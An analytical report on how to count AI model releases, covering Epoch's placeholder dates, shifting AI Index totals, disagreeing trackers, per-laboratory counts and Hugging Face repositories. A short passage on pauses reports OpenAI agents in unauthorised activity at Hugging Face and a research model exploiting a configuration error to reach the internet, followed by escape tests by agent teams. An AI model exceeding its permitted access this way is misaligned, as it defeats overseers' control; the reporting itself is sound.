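When Epoch knows only the month of a release, it enters the 15th as the day. When it knows only the year, it enters 1 July. These placeholders have little effect on a chart that spans decades, but they can badly distort statistics about the gaps between releases. If developers released four models in May and Epoch knew the exact day for only the first and last, it would date the other two 15 May, and the gap between them would appear to be zero days.

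| | True dates | Dates in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 2, 11, 20 and 28 May | 2, 15, 15 and 28 May |
| Gaps in days | 9, 9, 8 | 13, 0, 13 |
| Mean gap | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Median gap | 9 | 13 |

The mean stays the same because it depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of releases. The median rises by almost half, and two models that came out nine days apart now appear to have launched on the same day. Placeholders can also create false regularity, since a developer that released one model a month on scattered days would appear to release one every 28 to 31 days.

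A placeholder of the 15th is off by about seven and a half days on average if the true dates are spread evenly over the month. The five companies in the September ledger launched something every three days, so that error could easily put their releases in the wrong order. A placeholder of 1 July can be off by up to 183 days, and it puts models from the whole year in the third quarter.

Epoch's field guide lists no column that marks placeholder dates, but anyone with the file can test for them. The 15th of the month accounts for 12 days in 365, so about 3.3% of models should have that date by chance. A much larger share would indicate placeholders. Checking only whether a date is readable can miss them. *Data Dictionary*, the documentation for an independent analysis of Epoch's data, defines a date as "unclear" only if the software cannot parse it, so a placeholder such as 1 July would pass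 as a real date. The problem is more likely to affect older and more obscure models than recent flagship models, whose dates are probably accurate because their launch days are public knowledge.

### Several totals from one database

Epoch AI's *Downloads* offers four overlapping files and recommends the notable models for analysis. In late November 2026, the groups had these sizes:

| Group | Rule | Models |
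|---|---|---|
| All models | Passes the three tests | 3,731 |
| Notable | Meets at least one notability criterion | 1,128 |
| Large-scale | Used, or may have used, at least 10²³ FLOP in training | 521 |
| Frontier | In the top five by training compute at release | 138 |

These totals run from 1950, so they do not show how many models came out in any one year. Counts for a single year vary just as widely. For 2024, Malik found 944 models in the full file, while the latest AI Index has 98 notable ones. Epoch AI estimates that developers announced roughly two models a month above 10²⁵ FLOP that year, or about 24. The 944 are only the models that Epoch had recorded, although Malik takes them to mean that researchers published nearly three models a day. Uploads to Hugging Face run far higher.

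The definitions behind these groups aren't stable either. *Records* and *Downloads* define frontier models as the top five by compute at release, but Epoch AI's overview of the same dataset says top ten. *Inclusion* requires more than 5,000 citations for a highly cited model, while the database's front page requires more than 1,000. Epoch AI's changelog has only three entries. The 2 May 2025 entry notes a clarification of the frontier criterion but not what changed, and none mentions the citation threshold, so outsiders can't tell when Epoch raised it or whether staff applied the new figure to old models.

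The frontier file had about 137 rows in early 2026, according to *CPSC 573 Data Cleaning Report*, another student project, and 138 in November. It is hard to believe that only one model reached the top five in that time. If Epoch switched its cutoff from the top ten to the top five during those months, older models could have dropped out as new ones came in. Or Epoch may have been unable to rank many of the new models, because developers rarely disclose training compute and only 38% of all the records have a figure for it. In either case, the file is almost no use for measuring cadence in 2026.

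*Data Dictionary* states that there is no neutral definition of a frontier model and tries three. The first counts models that ranked in the top ten by compute over the year up to their release, the second counts all models above 10²³ FLOP, and the third counts each organisation's largest model of the calendar year. Because the third counts only one model per organisation per year, it cannot show whether an organisation is releasing models more often.

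Fixed thresholds have the opposite weakness. A company that releases four models every year and quadruples its training compute each year will go from zero models above a threshold to four without any change in cadence. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projection assumes more models each year, but most of the growth comes from larger training runs passing the fixed threshold.

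The number of models recorded above 10²³ FLOP also depends on how much of the search Epoch has completed. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identified 81 models above that line in April 2024 and another 86 that might be. By May 2025 Epoch had at least 324 that were likely to be above it, and the file reached about 491 rows in early 2026. By November 2026 the file had grown by only 30 more rows, while the whole database had gained almost 500 models. A real slowdown seems unlikely, because training at this scale costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which many companies can afford. It is more likely that Epoch's staff had not yet estimated the compute of many new entries.

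Epoch AI searches more thoroughly for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It reviewed the releases of seven companies known to have enough hardware, then looked through leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. By mid-2025 it had listed 33 models, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023, and another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out.

For some models on this short list, developers gave too few details, so Epoch estimated training compute from benchmark scores. When tested on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, Claude 3 Opus, estimated at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, could fall below the threshold. The list also includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training at the time, so at least one of the 33 models had not been released.

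Epoch does not count variants and fine-tunes of these models separately. Its compute projection uses a similar rule, which counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. Under this rule, 2023 had 70 notable models, 44 of them with known training compute. The AI Index listed 105 for 2023 in a snapshot from March 2025, when Epoch was preparing its projection. If both figures come from roughly the same data, about a third of that year's notable models were built on a base that Epoch had already counted.

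### Whether notable releases fell after 2023

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the first chapter of the AI Index 2026, reports 119 notable models for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025. The chapter's charts by access and by availability of training code have the same three totals, and its chart by sector also adds up to 95 for 2025, so these are the figures Stanford meant to publish. They may not show a real decline, because the previous year's edition has quite different totals for the same years.

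| Year of release | Snapshot of 17 March 2025 | Snapshot of 12 February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 51 | 37 | −27% |
| 2019 | 72 | 68 | −6% |
| 2020 | 54 | 50 | −7% |
| 2021 | 75 | 78 | +4% |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 | +6% |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 | +13% |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 | +61% |
| 2025 | – | 95 | – |

The count for 2024 rose by 37 in the eleven months after Stanford took its first snapshot, even though 2024 was already over by then. The most recent year gained the most and older years gained progressively less, as expected from a reporting lag. Both editions warn that totals may differ between editions because Epoch keeps adding new and historic models, but a reader who sees only one edition cannot tell how large the difference can be.

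The fall from 98 notable models in 2024 to 95 in 2025 is almost certainly an artefact, because Epoch had more than 13 months after the end of 2024 to complete that year's records, but only six weeks for 2025. It is fairer to compare the first snapshot after each year. Epoch had recorded 61 notable models for 2024 eleven weeks after that year ended, and 95 for 2025 after only six weeks. Releases may have increased, Epoch may have become faster at finding them, or both.

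Mixing editions causes errors in the other direction, making a decline look like growth. The 2025 edition credits the United States with 40 notable models in 2024 and China with 15, and the 2026 edition credits them with 50 and 30 in 2025. The 2026 chapter compares 2025 with a revised figure for 2024 and reports that releases declined in every major region. Comparing the two editions' figures directly would instead suggest that China doubled its output.

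The fall from 2023 to 2024 is harder to dismiss. In the older snapshot, 2023 was as recent as 2024 is in the newer one, and the count for 2023 grew by 13% between the two. The same growth would bring 2024 to 111, still below the 119 for 2023, though a proper correction for lag needs more than two snapshots. Stanford suggested in 2025 that the decline might come from larger training runs, more complex technology and the difficulty of finding new approaches. These explanations are plausible, but Stanford offered them for a drop of 44 models, which has since shrunk to 21.

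Reporting lag cannot explain why the counts for 2018, 2019 and 2020 fell, because late additions can only raise a count. Some models must have lost their notable status, moved to another year or been removed as duplicates. A higher citation threshold would explain the pattern well. Epoch used a threshold of 1,000 citations in its May 2025 report, and its website still had that figure in September. By June 2026, the threshold in *Inclusion* was 5,000. A 2018 research model with 2,000 citations would have qualified under the old threshold but would have to qualify on other grounds under the new one. This explanation isn't proven, since the front page never changed its figure and the AI Index publishes totals rather than lists of the models added or removed.

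A change like this also distorts the counts for recent years. A paper takes longer to reach 5,000 citations than 1,000, and Epoch noted in 2025 that even 1,000 can take years. Expensive commercial models can qualify on training cost or test scores as soon as they come out, so the delay mostly affects models from universities and small research groups.

The split by sector fits this explanation. According to the 2025 edition, industry produced 60% of the notable models of 2023, which is 63 models if the share applies to the older total and 71 if it applies to the newer one. In 2025 industry produced 87, while the number from everyone else fell to eight, from between 42 and 48 in 2023. The whole decline is outside industry, where a delay in citations would lower the count most. Some of the decline is probably real, since few universities can afford to train a model that beats the best commercial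 ones. But Stanford cautions that a count of zero for academia in 2024 means only that Epoch had not identified any notable academic models.

Epoch's report on compute thresholds examined a related decline, a slight fall since 2021 in the number of notable models with known training compute. Epoch attributed most of this to gaps in the data. Small models need time to collect citations or users, and leading developers have been publishing fewer training details. In a year-old copy of Epoch's database, the decline began even earlier, as one would expect if counts for recent years look low until more models are added. Epoch acknowledged that part of the decline could be real.

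Forecasts depend heavily on this judgement. If Epoch extends the growth since 2010, including the decline, it gets 162 notable models with known compute in 2030. It gets 310 if it assumes the decline is entirely due to lag and extends only the growth from 2010 to 2021.

The AI Index 2026 also has two sets of country counts for 2025. Its chapter lists 50 notable models for the United States and 30 for China, but Stanford HAI's web page for *Research and Development* lists 59 and 35. Stanford doesn't explain the difference in either place. The web figures add up to 94, leaving only one more model in a total of 95, yet the chapter lists five for South Korea and one each for four other places. The web figures could still fit that total because models with authors in two countries count twice, but they more likely come from a later copy of the data. The two documents also differ on how many people's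 drinking-water needs the annual water use of OpenAI's GPT-4o may exceed (12 million in the chapter and 1.2 million on the web page), so someone evidently edited one without the other. The US figure of 50 is safer to cite because it matches the chapter's charts and comes from a dated snapshot.

### How often the best model changes

A much stricter count includes a release only if it becomes the strongest model available. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. GPT-4 led the index for about a year until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a news report on an analysis by Epoch's Jaeho Lee. The lead then changed hands 17 times up to June 2026, or about seven times a year. During that period, the median leader lasted about seven weeks, and only OpenAI's o1 led for more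 than three months.

This avoids several of the problems with notable models. Nobody has to wait for citations, and a minor variant counts only if it scores higher than every earlier model. The count still depends on whether one tracks the leading model or the leading company. Globaia, a website that charts the index, counts 12 times that the lead has passed from one company to another since March 2023. All 17 changes of leading model fall within that period, so if both counts come from the same scores, at least five of the 17 were a company's new model overtaking one of its own.

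Many of the changes in the lead are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives o1 a score of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead on 31 March 2025 with 144.6, but its interval starts at 142.6, so o1 may still have been the better model. OpenAI's o3 took the lead 16 days later, and its interval overlaps with Gemini's. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or a little under two points every seven weeks. The intervals for these three models are between 2.8 and 4.7 points wide, so the typical step from one leader to the next is smaller than the uncertainty about a single score.

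The list of past leaders can change as well. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter of 8 July, the index now includes seven new benchmarks. New benchmarks can shift the scores of older models, and a small shift is enough to swap two leaders that were a point apart. A published count of lead changes therefore needs a snapshot date, as does a count of notable models.

Shorter stays at the top don't prove that progress has sped up. If the best score rises by 14 points a year and companies deliver that gain in two evenly spaced releases, each model leads for six months. With eight releases, each leads for about six and a half weeks, but the best score at the end of the year is the same. The Decoder notes that the steps have become faster but smaller since GPT-4, which more frequent releases would partly explain.

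### Using the records to measure cadence

The database is most useful for broad comparisons over several years, such as the rise of industry or the first appearance of models above a compute threshold. It can also help identify important models missing from another list. It should not be the main source for measuring gaps of days or weeks between releases, and it cannot yet show what happened in 2026. The notable file grew from 1,011 models on 2 May to 1,128 in late November, but the totals do not show how many of the additional 117 were released this year rather than added late from 2025 or earlier.

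An analyst could settle that by saving a dated copy of Epoch's files, which Epoch updates often, and comparing it with a later copy model by model. Models that appear only in the later copy, but with old release dates, would measure the lag directly. Models that lose their notable status would suggest a change in criteria. To count releases, the analyst should also remove models that Epoch lists as unreleased, check dates on the 15th or on 1 July against another source, and replace the dates for the leading laboratories with those on the developers' own pages.

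## Counting releases from frontier laboratories

A laboratory's own pages usually give the exact day a model came out, but every kind of page omits some releases, so a count has to combine several kinds. Doing this for Anthropic gives nine model names in 2023, six in 2024, seven in 2025 and 16 in 2026 up to 9 November. Published counts covering several laboratories follow such different rules that one includes 44 releases over three and a half years and another includes 59 in a single month.

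### What the laboratories' own records leave out

| Record | Useful for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement post | The day of the announcement and the model's public name | Small updates and later stages of access |
| System card, the developer's report on a model's tests | Evidence that the developer assessed the model | The day on which customers got access |
| API changelog | The launch day and the exact API name | Models without an API, and anything before the log begins |
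| Model list | What customers can use now | Models that the developer has withdrawn |
| Deprecation page | The names of old models | Launch dates |

The entries on announcement pages need sorting by hand. Anthropic's page has 79 articles, many about the company rather than its models. OpenAI has a page for releases alone, but it includes an image generator and a 7 October 2026 post about bringing GPT-6 to everyone in ChatGPT, which was a wider rollout of existing models. Google also publishes monthly round-ups, such as *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026), which combine models with news about apps and infrastructure.

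The same model can have different names on different pages. Anthropic mentions Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 in its launch post for Sonnet 5. Its API changelog, the *Claude Platform release notes*, has no entry for Sonnet 3.6, but it has one dated 22 October 2024 for an upgrade to Sonnet 3.5, which is evidently Sonnet 3.6. Anyone who merged the two pages by name would count that model twice.

The changelog begins on 10 May 2024, so it omits all of 2023 and the launch of Claude 3. It includes the return of Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 but not the suspension in June. Anthropic must also have edited the entry for 13 August 2025 after that date, because it contains a recommendation that customers move to Sonnet 4.5, which did not launch until 29 September. Since old entries can change, it is safer to save a dated copy of any changelog used as a source.

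Anthropic's *Model deprecations* fills part of the early gap. It lists nine API names from before Claude 3: Claude 1.0 to 1.3, Claude Instant 1.0 to 1.2, and Claude 2.0 and 2.1. It gives the dates Anthropic withdrew them but not the dates it released them. Later model IDs contain a date, but it isn't always the launch date. The changelog gives the launch day for ten of these models. The ID date matches it for four and is between five and 23 days too early for the other six. Opus 4.5, for example, has 1 November 2025 in its ID but launched on 24 November.

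Two other pages are useful as checks. Anthropic's release notes for the Claude apps repeat many of the API launches, so an analyst has to match the entries to avoid counting a launch twice. The independent site endoflife.date lists when support for each Claude model ended on Anthropic's API, but it does not cover Amazon's or Google's cloud services, where a model can remain available for longer.

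### Anthropic from 2023 to 2026

The count starts with every model launch in the changelog, then adds models from the deprecation page that came out before the changelog began. The last step is to mark restricted models and models that share weights, such as the pair in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). The table below counts API names, so the upgraded Sonnet 3.5 is a separate entry.

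| Year | API names | Open to ordinary customers | Launch days | New generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9 | Up to 9 | Unknown | 2 |
| 2024 | 6 | 6 | 4 to 6 | 1 |
| 2025 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 2026, to 9 November | 16 | 12 | 13 | 1 |

The row for 2023 assumes that all nine early models came out that year. The first Claude appeared in March 2023, and the IDs of the Claude 3 models begin at the end of February 2024, so the assumption is unlikely to be far off. Launch days in 2024 are given as a range because the changelog does not cover the launches of the three Claude 3 models. The four restricted names in 2026 are Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered by invitation from 7 April, and the three Mythos models that accompanied a Fable model.

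Whether Anthropic has sped up since 2023 depends on what is counted. Counted by name, 2023 had more releases than 2024 or 2025, because Anthropic gave each small revision of Claude 1 its own number. Counted by generation, the company has slowed from two releases a year to one. The clearest comparison is between 2025 and 2026, because the dates are complete and the launches cover similar stretches of the year. In 2025 Anthropic had six launch days between 24 February and 24 November, an average of 55 days apart. In 2026 it had 12 launches open to ordinary customers between 5 February and 9 November, an average of 25 days apart.

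Most of that increase comes from Fable, a product line that did not exist in 2025 and had three releases in 2026. Opus releases rose from three to five. Anthropic released three Sonnet models and one Haiku in both years, so customers who use only Sonnet had no more new versions to test in 2026 than in 2025, even though the company launched models about twice as often.

### Why published counts disagree

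The trackers below are examples of counting methods, and none is an authority on the true number. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* is an analysis from June 2026. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) is a machine-generated report based on someone else's tracker. Segreto's *The Release Clock* (2026) counts flagships, and Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) is a Hindi news report. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (2026), the investor Tomasz Tunguz uses the catalogue of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity* gives monthly totals for the tracker behind the September ledger.

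| Source | Whose models | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiftAlerts | 5 laboratories | Flagships and major versions | 44 from 2023 to June 2026 |
| Segreto | 7 laboratories | Flagship text and reasoning models | 8, 12 and 24 in 2023, 2024 and 2025; 23 in the first half of 2026 |
| Keenable | 10 laboratories | Public language models | 21, 55 and 84 in 2023, 2024 and 2025; 55 in 2026 to 31 July |
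| Amar Ujala | 4 companies | Major models | 44 in 2026 to 18 November |
| Tunguz | Major laboratories | Models in a test catalogue | About 20 a month since November 2025 |
| LM Market Cap | Every provider in its catalogue | Every name on sale | 59 in September 2026 |

The counts differ partly because they cover different laboratories. Keenable attributes 32 of the 223 releases it has counted since 2018 to the French company Mistral, which SwiftAlerts and Segreto both leave out. LM Market Cap's 59 entries for September include 14 batch services and six aliases. Of the other 39, 24 come from providers outside the five companies in the September ledger, and many of those providers, such as Upstage and Aion Labs, would not be on most people's lists of frontier laboratories.

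The number of releases depends more on what a tracker counts as a release than on its start date. SwiftAlerts counts 11 OpenAI releases since 2023, and Keenable counts 63 since 2018. At least 55 of Keenable's 63 date from 2023 or later, because only eight entries in its whole list are earlier. LM Market Cap lists 100. SwiftAlerts counts OpenAI's main models, Keenable counts every public language model, and LM Market Cap counts the model names that a customer can request.

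SwiftAlerts also doesn't follow its own rule. It excludes point releases so that a company can't raise its count by inflating version numbers, yet its examples of qualifying models include GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5. Anthropic released nine models to ordinary customers between July 2025 and 20 June 2026, when SwiftAlerts published its analysis. SwiftAlerts counts six for roughly the same period but doesn't list them, so there is no way to check which ones it counted. They could be the five Opus models plus one other. Keenable's total for Anthropic is much easier to reconcile with the count from Anthropic's own pages. Keenable counts 27 releases up to the end of July 2026, and the count from Anthropic's pages includes 29 that were open to ordinary customers.

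The rule for dating a release matters most when totals are small. The three GPT-5.6 models were previewed in June 2026 and became generally available in July, so the choice between those dates could noticeably change a half-year total like Segreto's 23.

Catalogues of models on sale may undercount releases from earlier years. LM Market Cap's listings start in May 2023, after GPT-4 launched, and include none for March 2024, although Claude 3 Haiku's ID is dated 7 March. At least six of its 30 Anthropic entries are batch services, so it lists at most 24 Anthropic models, while Anthropic's own pages listed 33 by the time Haiku 5.5 came out. The missing models are probably ones that customers can no longer buy. If so, releases will seem to accelerate even if the true pace is constant.

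LM Market Cap's summary statistics also need checking. The page gives an average of about 11.2 models a month over the last 12 months, but its monthly figures for that period average nearly 26. The lower number comes from spreading the whole catalogue of 470 models over three and a half years. The site also labels Moondream, a small developer, as "Decelerating" although both of its models came out in the last 30 days. It divides the two models by one month for the overall rate but by three months for the recent rate, so a new company appears to be slowing down.

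Some totals are too loosely defined to compare. AI Sustained's newsletter *Issue 003* (2026) reports that the tracker LLM Stats counted 255 "frontier-class" releases in the first quarter of 2026. LM Market Cap lists only 51 for the same quarter, including duplicates. It is unlikely that all 255 models were near the frontier.

Keenable's count of releases quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, and Segreto's tripled. The counts differ for 2026. Segreto found almost as many flagships in the first half of the year as in all of 2025. Keenable counted 55 releases in seven months, a rate of about 94 a year, which is only 12% more than in 2025. Tunguz found no trend in the monthly total from November 2025 to August 2026. The growth in 2026 may therefore have been mostly in models that their developers present as flagships, while the total number of language models from large laboratories hardly changed.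 Different rosters could produce the same pattern, and applying both counting rules to the same roster would test this.

### How Meta's rate came out as zero

SwiftAlerts calculates each laboratory's rate from its releases over the previous four quarters. For the year to mid-2026, the rates are six for Anthropic, five for OpenAI, four for Google, two for DeepSeek and zero for Meta, which, according to SwiftAlerts, had not shipped a frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025.

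That was wrong by more than two months. Artificial Analysis published an article on Meta's new model, "Muse Spark: Meta is back in the AI race", on 8 April 2026. That date falls in the last of the four quarters, so Meta's rate should have been at least one.

SwiftAlerts probably left out Muse Spark because of how it looked for models. Its method describes Meta's releases as "Llama 1 through 4", but Meta had dropped the Llama name for its new flagship, so a search for the next Llama would have found nothing. The lack of a public API is a less likely explanation. Muse Spark may not have had one at first, as LM Market Cap's earliest entry for the family is Muse Spark 1.1, on 16 July. But SwiftAlerts does not require an API, and it does not mention considering and rejecting Muse Spark.

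Meta would still have ranked last with one more release counted, but it would have looked like a company that had just returned after a year's absence rather than one "in decline", as SwiftAlerts put it. Meta then released four more Muse models by 2 September and another two in October.

LM Market Cap produces a second false zero for Meta by splitting the company into two rows. The "Meta" row has eight models, none from the last 90 days, while the "meta" row has nine, including seven from that period. The first row apparently holds the Llama models and the second the Muse models. The site labels both rows as decelerating, although together they show that Meta had recently become much more active. The site also treats the owner of OpenAI's aliases as a separate laboratory and suggests watching it for an announcement because it has been quiet for 56 days.

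When a count shows no releases for a large company, researchers should always search that company's own news page without including a model name in the query. Google's later change of model names could cause a similar error. As TecAdmin notes, Carbon, Hydrogen and the other Gemini 4 names replace the old Pro and Flash branding, so a program that searches for the next Gemini Pro could miss the whole series.

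### Are only Anthropic and OpenAI speeding up?

SwiftAlerts made its charts to test a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. On 19 June 2026, Mollick argued that even limited self-improvement by AI should lead laboratories to ship models and products more often. He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts agreed that two laboratories were accelerating and three were not, though it reported that Google had "sprinted" in the second quarter.

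The five months after Mollick's post are a better test of his claim, because he could not have chosen it to fit them. The table below counts models that ordinary customers could use, except Muse Spark, whose first form of access is uncertain. The figures for OpenAI and Google come from Amar Ujala's list, Anthropic's from its changelog, and Meta's from Artificial Analysis and LM Market Cap.

| Company | January to June 2026 | 1 July to 18 November 2026 |
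|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 10 |
| Google | 3 | 8 |
| Meta | 1 | 6 |

The second period is 40 days shorter than the first, so even Anthropic's release rate rose slightly, but Google's and Meta's rose far more. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI were not the only laboratories speeding up, whether or not they had been in June.

OpenAI's result depends heavily on which release date is used. Dating the three GPT-5.6 models to their June preview changes its figures from four and ten to seven and seven, and most of the acceleration disappears. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 on 30 June, and launching it a day later would have changed the company's figures to five and seven. These totals are too small to rank companies finely. Google's rise from three to eight and Meta's from one to six don't depend on a date so close to the boundary, although one of Meta's six, Muse Spark Open,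 may be an open copy of an earlier model.

Evidence for other laboratories is weaker. SwiftAlerts describes DeepSeek as releasing a model every quarter without accelerating, but the rate it lists for DeepSeek is two a year. According to LM Market Cap, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, released models about twice as fast in the last 90 days as over their whole histories, while xAI released them more slowly. Those comparisons include batch services and probably leave out withdrawn models, so they are suggestive at best.

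Mollick's claim also covers products and the software around models. A laboratory could use AI to improve its coding tool every week without releasing models any faster, and those improvements would not appear in a count of model releases.

### Possible reasons for faster releases

SwiftAlerts describes how AI-assisted development could shorten the time between models. Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code to write training and testing software for the next Claude, and OpenAI's engineers use Codex in the same way. A better model then helps produce its successor sooner. The released model's weights do not change during this process, so the improvement appears only in the next release. SwiftAlerts notes that a faster cadence is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

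If internal tools were the main cause, the laboratories with the best ones should have accelerated first. Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead in mid-2026, which fits. Google's later acceleration is harder to interpret. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini Update* (2026) reports that Google announced at the beginning of December that Gemini now plays a significant part in developing new models, but Google's run of releases had begun in July. The announcement date doesn't show whether its engineers were already using Gemini heavily in July, which would support the explanation, or whether the releases sped up for other reasons.

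Money and staff could have the same effect, because a company with more computers and researchers can develop several models in parallel. SwiftAlerts cites two prominent moves in the week of 19 June: Noam Shazeer joined OpenAI, and John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. These moves can't explain earlier releases, and Google sped up after losing Jumper. SwiftAlerts also cites FlashAttention-4, a method for using Nvidia's chips more efficiently, which came out in March. It may well have made training cheaper, but other laboratories could use it too, so it does little to explain a difference between them.

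Smaller steps between releases are easier to see in the data. Tunguz found that large gains, of at least three points on Artificial Analysis's capability index, came about 3.5 months apart, while major laboratories released about 20 models a month. Keenable's stricter measure shows that frontier gains have not closely followed release counts. It averages the gaps between the five most recent models to take the lead on one benchmark index. The average fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then grew to 28 by July 2026, while Segreto's count of flagships was rising.

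The intervals between Anthropic's Opus releases also shortened. In 2025, Opus 4.1 came after 75 days and Opus 4.5 after another 111. In 2026, the longest interval was 73 days and the shortest was 42. But Anthropic's launches doubled mainly because it added the Fable line, and its rivals were also expanding their ranges. OpenAI's recent models come in up to four variants (Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna), and Gemini 4 began with four. More variants per generation would increase the count even if each generation took as long to develop as before.

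Competition probably affects the day of a launch more than the yearly total. AI Sustained lists three major releases in nine days in April 2026: Opus 4.7 on the 16th, GPT-5.5 on the 23rd and DeepSeek V4 on the 24th. On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI launched Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models on the same day. A company with a finished model can launch it early to answer a rival, but only once per model. Competition raises the yearly total only if it leads companies to build more models or accept smaller improvements between releases.

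Of these explanations, a wider range of models and smaller steps have the best support, because the release records show both. But they describe what changed, not why laboratories were able to do it. Separating the effects of AI assistance from those of money would require figures that companies rarely publish, such as how many staff and how much computing time each model took.

### Pauses and a shelved model

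OpenAI released no new language model between the general launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. During those 56 days, the company was reviewing its models' activity after its agents were involved in unauthorised activity at Hugging Face in July. The length of the gap is not remarkable, since 77 days passed between GPT-5.5 and the general launch of GPT-5.6.

In September, OpenAI formally paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted systems, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. It did not disclose the restart until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after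 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days, so it began around 20 September.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, all during the 11 days when its most advanced training was paused. The models were presumably finished, or nearly finished, before the pause began. Anyone judging OpenAI's activity by its launches would have concluded that it was working faster than usual. One could also wrongly infer a slowdown from October, when the only new language model was GPT-6.1 Terra on the 26th. The pause could have caused that quieter month, but a 27-day gap between releases is too ordinary to attribute to it.

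Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra had a clearer effect. It removed one model from the count and left OpenAI's flagship line without a new version for 75 days, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra alongside GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. During that gap, on 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports. The model counts as a release if the measure is first outside access, but not if it is general availability, and Amar Ujala's count of 14 OpenAI models does not include it.

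Google had no comparable gap. After Argon, it launched Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon between 10 and 18 November, then Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate in early December.

Anthropic postponed pretraining to January 2027, a date that is easy to enter wrongly in a release database. The HuffPost Greece headline reports that the new Claude's release was moved to January, although the article itself gets the date right. Omni's Swedish report, *Anthropic senarelägger släpp*, describes a six-week wait before Anthropic's newest version reaches the public. The delay to pretraining is the more credible account because it matches other reports of Amodei's essay. A count should therefore not include January 2027 as a launch date, and any resulting gap in Anthropic's releases will come well after the postponement.

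## Counting open-weight checkpoints on model hubs

Hugging Face users uploaded about 1.18 million models in 2025, while Epoch AI lists only 95 notable models for that year. Most models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, and many are compressed, converted or lightly retrained copies of other people's models. The hub is still a useful record of when developers published weights and how quickly others adapted them, but anyone counting launches has to remove nearly all of its entries first.

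### What a repository records

*Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*, by Horwitz and colleagues, maps the models on Hugging Face. Its data include this entry for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model in Alibaba's Qwen family.

| Field | QwQ-32B | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Created | 5 March 2025 | The developer may have set up the page before uploading the files |
| Last changed | 11 March 2025 | The change could be new weights or a corrected typo |
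| Downloads | 169,234 | One user can account for many |
| Tags | Text generation, chat, English and others | Uploaders choose many of them |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | A derivative's licence may conflict with its parent's |
| Base model | Qwen2.5-32B | Uploaders can leave this empty or name the wrong parent |
| Relation to base | Fine-tune | Uploaders can get this wrong too |

Hugging Face stores repositories with Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. Git records each saved change as a commit with its own date and identifier. A program that loads a model by name normally gets the newest commit, so a repository's name works like an alias and a commit identifier works like a snapshot. QwQ-32B's page changed six days after its creation, and the list of files changed in that commit would show whether Alibaba replaced the weights that day. A count of repositories misses replaced weights,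 so a count of checkpoints has to use the commit history.

Hugging Face records a download when a computer requests certain files from a repository, according to Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*. Automated software tests can request the same model every time they run, and fetching a whole repository can count more than once. According to AI World, some people also download a model repeatedly to inflate its count. The atlas data give two download figures for each model, evidently one for recent weeks and one for its lifetime. The two are identical for QwQ-32B, which was new, but are 3.2 million and 5.6 million for DeepSeek-R1, so anyone setting a download threshold has to specify which figure it uses.

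When an owner deletes a repository or makes it private, the repository and its creation date disappear from the public list. A list made today therefore undercounts past uploads, and the undercount is probably larger for older months, because owners have had longer to remove those repositories. The reporting lag in Epoch's database has the opposite effect, making recent periods look too empty. Saved copies of the hub's records help, but each has its own rules for inclusion. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) covers 851,000 models, while Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million.

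### One launch, many repositories

Developers often publish a model in several sizes and file formats, each with its own repository. Alibaba says it has put out more than 460 Qwen models, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google*, but they came out in fewer launches. Hugging Face doesn't always distinguish repositories from launches in its own reports. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) writes that Baidu went from no releases on the site in 2024 to over 100 in 2025. "Releases" almost certainly means repositories, since a hundred launches in a year would be about two a week.

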